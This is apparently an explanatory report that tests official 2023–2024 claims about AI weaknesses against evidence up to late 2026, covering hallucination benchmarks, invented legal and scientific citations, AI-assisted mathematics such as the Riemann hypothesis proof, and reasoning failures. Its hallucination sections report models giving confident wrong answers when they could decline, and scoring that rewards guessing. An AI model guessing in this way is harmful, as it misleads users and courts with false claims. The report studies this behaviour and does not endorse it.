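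Several newer benchmarks correct faults in SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 questions, cleaned after its makers found wrong answers in the original key. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from researchers at Google, uses questions on subjects that many people look up. Each answer must appear in Wikipedia, which models have almost certainly seen in training, so a wrong answer suggests poor recall more than missing data.

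The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson and colleagues built from 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software engineering. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident and explain that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

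In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revised question set that removed the questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised set with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Contamination is unlikely to explain the rise, because scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

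The published scores also make it possible to work out roughly how often three of the models were wrong.

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original questions | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised questions | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised questions | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

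Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon improved on GPT-5 in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but when it lacks the answer, it still gives a wrong one 69% of the time instead of declining. This figure, its hallucination rate, is often misread as the share of its answers that are false, which is about a quarter. Gemini 4 Carbon answers somewhat fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but declines much more often, so about 7% of its answers are false.

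These percentages do not describe everyday use. Test makers select questions that leading models get wrong, and Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only a specialist could answer. A person who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of water is much less likely to get a false answer.

### Long answers, documents and web search

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for replies to typical ChatGPT requests with web search enabled. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of replies, compared with 22% for the older o3. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using an AI grader, but they reflect ordinary use more closely than any set of quiz questions does.

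The FACTS researchers also tested models with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro, the overall leader at the launch in December 2025, scored 83.8% on that part and 76.4% on the closed-book part. The two parts use different questions, so the difference does not show how much search helps.

The same model scored lower, at 69.0%, when it had to answer from a supplied document. To pass, a reply had to address the request and contain nothing that the document did not support. A single unsupported sentence could fail a long reply, so the score does not mean that 31% of the sentences were wrong. Still, NIST's definition includes this kind of departure from the source, and neither better memory nor web search prevents it. Some testers now treat it as disqualifying. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, an agent gets no credit for work that contains a material hallucination,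 even if the work meets every other criterion.

### News, courts and scientific papers

The largest audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, counting missing context and poor sourcing as well as false statements. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers, and serious sourcing problems affected 31%.

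Broadcasters compete with these products for an audience, so they have a reason to grade strictly. But 20% is double the threshold of one in ten, even though the assistants could search the web. The BBC's first audit, from February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers, though in a smaller test. The answers in the larger audit date from mid-2025, so they come from models several generations older than those of December 2026.

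Invented legal cases became widely known in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six non-existent decisions supplied by ChatGPT. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases and was growing by several a day.

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two models write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The affected papers had all passed peer review.

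The court cases and conference papers do not show how often a model invents a source, because nobody knows how many references people obtained from AI. The number of invented sources found can rise while the error rate falls. As a hypothetical example, if lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings in one year and 2% contained a false case, there would be 200 bad filings. If they used it for 200,000 filings two years later and 0.5% contained one, there would be 1,000. Opposing lawyers and judges have also learned to look for invented cases, which raises the count further.

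An invented case reaches a judge only if somebody files it without checking that it exists. That person may be a lawyer or, as in many of the decisions in Charlotin's database, someone without a lawyer. The counts therefore measure human carelessness as well as model error. They still show that the failure continued after 2024 and that professional review does not reliably catch it.

### Which remedies worked

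The UK government suggested three remedies in its discussion paper, and developers have adopted all of them to some extent.

One proposed remedy was to connect models to stores of reliable knowledge. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. Retrieval helped, but by less than the vendors' advertising had implied. A retrieved case may be real but irrelevant, or the model may misstate what the court decided. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

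The second remedy, improved fine-tuning, has a mixed record. The same researchers cite evidence that training on human feedback reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. Where human raters favour confident answers, training on their feedback can increase the false statements it is meant to reduce.

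The third remedy, teaching models what they do and do not know, now looks the most promising. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the scoring rule derived above into a training method. The penalty for a wrong answer varies during training, so the model scores highest when it reports its confidence accurately. Before this training, a Qwen3 model's stated confidence had almost no connection with whether it was right, but afterwards its answers were more often right when its stated confidence was higher. Among the leading models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini showed a similar pattern. The test questions were mathematical, so the result may not fully apply to questions about dates and names.

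o4-mini's place on that list is a warning. In the SimpleQA test it answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. A model can have some measure of its own uncertainty and still not act on it, unless its developers also train it to decline.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that at least one developer has done so. Google has not explained how it achieved them, and the gain has a drawback that users may not welcome, because the model leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. Someone who gets "I don't know" from one chatbot can ask another that will guess, so companies have a commercial reason to prefer answers, regardless of what the benchmarks reward.

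### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular false answers, stated with confidence | GPT-5 with web search, August 2025, by OpenAI's own count | The best model is wrong on about 5% of hard questions without search; another leading model is wrong on 22% | Narrowed |
| Whether current architectures can fully solve the problem | Not applicable | Proofs rule out a model that is always right, but not one that declines when unsure | Cannot be scored |
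| Commonly inventing facts, including biographical ones | The same GPT-5 result | Leading models know more, and some decline far more often | Narrowed |
| Commonly inventing citations | None | Invented references still reached courts in late 2025 and a leading conference's papers; their rate per reference is unknown | Persists |
| Not reliably avoiding false statements | None | About 7% of the answers that the most cautious leading model gives to hard questions are false | Persists |
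| NIST's statement that confabulation can occur | Not applicable | It still occurs, but NIST gave no rate to test | Cannot be scored |

The verdict on citations depends partly on how much harm an invented one can do. A few incidents would normally be weak evidence, but citing a single invented case can get a lawyer fined and lose the client the lawsuit. Repeating Walters and Wilder's test on the models of late 2026, with and without web search, would show whether "commonly" is still accurate.

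Annex A's sentence about architectures cannot be scored because of the word "fully". No finite test can show that a model will never state a falsehood, and failures in today's models do not prove that a later model with the same architecture would also fail.

Models are still far from reliable, because even rare errors add up over a briefing with dozens of claims. A careful person also makes mistakes, but can mark doubtful figures for a colleague to check. A model that did this accurately could be safe to use well before it stopped making errors, but its scores on the usual benchmarks would not reflect this ability.

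## Mathematics and new ideas

Anyone with enough training can check a mathematical answer or proof, so the record of what models could do in mathematics is unusually clear. GPT-4 did badly in an American school competition in 2023. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. The official assessments made three claims relevant to this change.

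| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10 | UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | Published exam results | More training data with numerical reasoning, better prompts, calculation tools |
| The transformer architecture has "fundamental limitations in performing arbitrary compositional reasoning", of unclear practical relevance | UK government, interim report, May 2024 | One cited study | None |
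| AI is not capable of "developing entirely novel complex ideas" | The same report | Agreement among most experts | None |

The threshold for the first claim is that leading public models answer most questions correctly in a competition at least as hard as the AMC 10. The threshold for the second is that they usually solve formal problems that take many steps. The third has no obvious threshold because it depends on what counts as "entirely novel".

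### From a school competition to full marks

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for students of about 16 and younger. The contest has 25 multiple-choice questions with five options each. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing, so random guessing would earn 30 points on average and a blank paper would earn 37.5.

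A single 25-question paper is a noisy measure, though. GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12, which is meant for older students. Alongside the poor result, the UK government noted that GPT-4 ranked in the top 11% on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam.

High scorers on the AMC papers can enter a harder competition, the AIME. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, the date used here for the threshold.

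Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write full proofs for six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, the minimum for gold, within the contest's time limits. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026).

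### What the theorems about transformers prove

The written reasoning of models like o1 matters for the second claim, because the theoretical limits depend on how much a model writes down.

A transformer, the type of network behind most leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Most of the work within a layer happens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another, however long the question is. For example, suppose someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups and asks for their final order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. A deep network may have enough layers to follow ten swaps, but it would need a shortcut for ten thousand.

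Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) formalized this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The cup problem is outside that class if a standard conjecture, unproved at the time, is true.

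In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), they let the network write intermediate steps and read them back. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square, the network can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. To see why, take an invented network of 100 layers:

- If it answers at once, at most 100 layers of work follow one another.
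- If it first writes 2,000 tokens, it finishes each one before starting the next, so up to 100 × 2,000 = 200,000 layers of work follow one another.

For the cups, the model can write down the new order after each swap, and every step is then easy.

These theorems describe what a network could do with suitable parameters, but training may not find them. The positive result also assumes that every written step is right, which becomes less likely as the chain gets longer. Neither theorem covers how to choose which steps to try, which is usually the hard part of research.

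The theorems also do not explain every simple mistake. For example, the question about odd and even numbers of ones that GPT-5.2 got wrong is in TC⁰.

The interim report's statement about the architecture was therefore correct in theory. In practice, the limit matters most when a model answers immediately, which is consistent with GPT-6 Astra having a much shorter time horizon when it doesn't write out its reasoning.

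### Training on answers that a program can check

Prompting earlier models to show their steps had already helped, but reinforcement learning made the steps much more useful. One common version works like this:

1. The developer collects problems with known answers.
2. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't.
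4. The training program subtracts the average score for that problem from each solution's score. It makes the text of solutions above the average more probable and the text of those below it less probable.

If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right solution then counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every solution counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

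In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model with automatic scoring and no worked solutions from people. This training raised the share of 2024 AIME problems the model solved from 15.6% to 71.0%. The closest remedy in Annex A was more training data on numerical reasoning, but in DeepSeek's method the model writes the new solutions itself.

A solution can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, so a proof needs a stricter check than comparing final answers. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A model can then make thousands of attempts and have each one checked reliably. Google DeepMind trained its 2024 olympiad system this way. The same method probably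 explains much of the success of the models behind the research results of 2026, but companies publish little about how they trained those models.

### Navier–Stokes and who had the idea

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems have no solution known in advance, and AI progress on them was modest in 2025. When mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

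The Navier–Stokes problem was much harder. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then:

y = 1 / (1 − t)

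It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1.

The prize version allows an outside force on the fluid if the force is mathematically smooth, according to Quanta Magazine. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can occur under such a force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). People had already done important work on related questions. In 2013, the mathematicians Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed likely to blow up under the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction.

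The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about unpublished work he had been doing on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before the announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

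The proof cannot settle the dispute, because two teams that found a method independently could write similar proofs. Records of what OpenAI's staff knew and told the agents would be better evidence. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the method, but they turned it into a complete proof in under four days.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, blowup with no outside force. They too had relied heavily on AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao (November 2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

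### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. For a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The possible size of this error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. For large enough s, the function is:

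ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from one well-understood family, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error in the estimated number of primes up to x is at most √x × ln x / (8π) for all but small values of x. When x is a million, this limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

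In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, drawing on decades of human research, had raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the model had tried about 650 ideas that failed and that people had given it little except encouragement. The magazine judged that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

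In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis under which the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they might lie. Human experts worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

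- **The statement.** Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a slightly different one.
- **The logic.** Several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, which itself assumes set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

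Alpöge's account of the work appears in Borretti (2026), *Re: Riemann*. As a student, he had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. He directed the work towards combining two very different ideas that appeared in a simplified setting, then found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

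Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone. He points to the months of expert guidance and to Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines that people wrote over several years. The August attempt gives his conclusion some support, since a model with little human help tried to solve the hypothesis and failed. The comparison is imperfect because Alpöge may have used a stronger model and had more time.

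It is harder to judge how much of the proof is new. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes one of the two ideas he started from as "new and shocking". Two days after the release, Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. His description would fit a new connection between known areas better than a new type of mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years.

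Experts had not expected a proof so soon. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI's help. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

### Results with less human guidance

Alpöge's guidance makes it difficult to tell what Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone. The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems, though OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*).

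The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. That rate is far from reliable, but the results come close to the independent mathematical discovery that the AI100 panel called an open challenge in 2021. People still chose the problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, so human readers have to verify the rest.

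Another October result overturned an assumption that computer scientists had used for decades. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Known methods took roughly n² steps, and researchers assumed no method could lower the exponent. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowered the exponent to 1.9992. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

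The practical gain is tiny, since the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps even for a billion numbers, ignoring other overhead. The result matters because it shows that the assumed barrier does not exist. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026). The attack effectively halves a key's strength in bits. A drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the attacker's work by 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

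### Whether anyone can score "entirely novel"

If "entirely novel" means that an idea draws on no earlier work, hardly any human idea qualifies. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a link that other mathematicians had found, yet nobody doubts that the proof was original. Under this definition, no observable result would settle the claim.

A weaker reading, that AI cannot produce a complex result that experts did not already have, is no longer true. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Williams calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

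A test that falls between these readings is whether AI can develop a concept that other researchers then use on their own problems. This would be a good test of the interim report's wording, but it takes years to apply, and the 2026 results are too recent.

Any such test must also establish where an idea came from, which can be difficult, as a dispute in biology shows. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he did not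 allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). That statement addresses the suspicion of copying but not Mestre's main point about human guidance. Anthropic could help resolve that point by publishing every instruction its staff gave the agents.

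### Outside mathematics

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Marcus replies, in effect, that few other fields have anything like Lean. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

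Yudkowsky and Williams both think the methods worked because the results could be checked, so they disagree mainly about how much other work can be. The results on HAWK and 3SUM give some support to Yudkowsky's view because they extend beyond pure mathematics, but researchers can also check an attack or an algorithm precisely. The enzyme system is different because learning its function takes laboratory work. The agents found the system in less than a day, but its function was still unknown in early October. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

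### Verdicts

| What is scored | First result to meet the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor results in school competitions | o1, December 2024 | The best systems get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematicians use models in research | Gone |
| Limits of the transformer in principle | Not applicable | The theorems still hold, but no test of a model could overturn them | Cannot be scored |
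| The same limits as a practical barrier to formal reasoning | o1, December 2024 | Written reasoning extends what models can do; answers without it remain limited | Narrowed |
| No "entirely novel" ideas, read strictly | Not applicable | Hardly any human idea would qualify | Cannot be scored |
| No complex results that experts lacked | The Erdős unit distance result, May 2026 | AI has produced many, some with expert guidance and some from a single prompt | Narrowed |

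The last verdict relies on an exception to the rule that unreleased models do not count. The proofs count as evidence of what AI can do because outsiders can check them without access to the model that produced them. They do not show that models sold to the public could do the same, so the verdict is "narrowed" rather than "gone".

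## Rewording, simple mistakes and claims about understanding

A model that succeeds at research mathematics can still fail at much easier tasks. Official assessments from 2023 and 2024 described simple mistakes and suggested possible causes, such as memorised patterns or a lack of common sense. Tests can check the first four claims in the table, which are about what models do. The last three are harder to test because they also concern what models understand.

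| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models "perform less well when a question is reworded" to differ from their training text | UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | A 2023 study of altered tasks | None |
| Models often use "overly-simple heuristics" that would fail on similar problems | The same paper | Three 2023 studies | None |
| In some instances, models fail to apply what they learned "in very basic ways" | The same paper | A 2023 study of reversed facts | None |
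| Models "often fail at relatively simple problems" | UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | Two 2023 studies | None given with the claim |
| Reasoning can be "brittle" and "overly influenced by superficial similarities" | UK government, interim report, May 2024 | Published studies | Experts disagreed on whether larger models would be enough |
| Models "may not have identified the underlying causal basis" of a correct answer | The same report | One cited study | The same disagreement |
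| There is "a lack of strong evidence" that models can reliably infer other people's beliefs | UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | Published studies | Possibly a different architecture |

As before, a claim that uses "often" no longer holds if the failure rate is below one in ten. The claim about rewording is a comparison, so it no longer holds if leading models do about as well on unfamiliar versions of a task as on familiar ones.

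### Familiar tasks with new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks but kept the method of solving them, and called the results counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9. To add 35 and 46, a person first adds 5 and 6, which makes one nine and two ones, so they write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82, whereas in base 10 it would be 81. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

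A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers added an easier question about each rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. In some arithmetic tests, accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero.

The errors suggest that familiarity mattered. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. In logic problems, they were right more often when the premises were true in the real world, although that has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it.

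Some of the drop may occur because the unfamiliar versions of the tasks are harder. Base 11 has one more digit to handle than base 10, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the two versions equally hard.

Performance still dropped in later tests with a similar design. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models problems whose premises contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with seven billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with three billion. Results from models this small are weak evidence about leading models, but GPT-5 also did worse in 2025 when researchers disguised the names in planning problems.

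The discussion paper's claim about shortcuts drew on other experiments from 2023. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues gave models multiplication problems and logic puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps grew, and they concluded that models were matching parts of each problem to similar parts in their training data. Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

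Sato's results for GPT-5.2 suggest that models have become better at multiplication since then, but a long run of correct answers doesn't show whether a model uses a general method.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts in one order and asked about them in the reverse order. One fact was that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, and in one set the description always came before the name. The largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given a description from this set, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. Larger models, more facts and extra paraphrases did not help.

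The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real people. It could identify celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The 33% is generous, because one right answer in ten tries counted as a success.

The way developers train models offers a likely explanation. A model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so reading "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Nothing in that sentence directly trains the model to produce A after B. Two later studies support this explanation:

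- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversed test on which Llama scored zero.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact. The models did far better on reversed questions, even when the total amount of computation stayed the same.

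The failure does not occur when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse such a fact. A chatbot that finds a page about Tom Cruise's family through web search therefore has the information it needs to answer either question. A model that reasons in writing may also get around the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother.

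In May 2024, the UK government illustrated the problem using the fact that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany. The example correctly describes what a model learns from a single sentence, but it would be a poor test of a real model because many web pages state that fact in both orders. A fair test of late-2026 models would switch off web search and use facts that appear in only one order in the training text.

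### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough recent test of simple mistakes is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

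They built the test as follows:

1. They collected elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media and sorted them into 23 skills, such as counting objects or following the moves of a hidden item.
2. They wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries.
3. They wrote variations on each question, changing details such as names or layout but not the skill involved. Each variation also had to defeat at least one model.
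4. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper. The researchers dropped those that fewer than three people got right, and then removed ambiguous questions.
5. This left 136 groups, each with one original question and three variations.

The second step matters most for interpreting the results because it excluded simple questions that all five models answered correctly every time. The scores therefore do not show how often models fail at everyday questions, and the true failure rate is probably much lower. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target them.

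Each model tried every question six times without tools. From those tries, the researchers calculated how often the model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The first five models in the table are the most consistent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
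| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five therefore scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its chance of 16 right answers in a row would be:

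0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

Its actual score of 92.4% is much higher because nearly all its errors came from a few questions that it almost always got wrong. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so asking it again would rarely help. Weaker models vary more from one try to the next.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

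Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. Many of the mistakes were small and easy for a user to miss, such as a count off by one.

More written reasoning helps models with symbols but hardly at all with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on pictures and worst on logic and calculation.

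People also made mistakes, answering the 136 original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the leading models' single-try scores. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because their own answers determined which questions stayed in the test. They attempted each question only once, so the test does not show whether people are more consistent than models.

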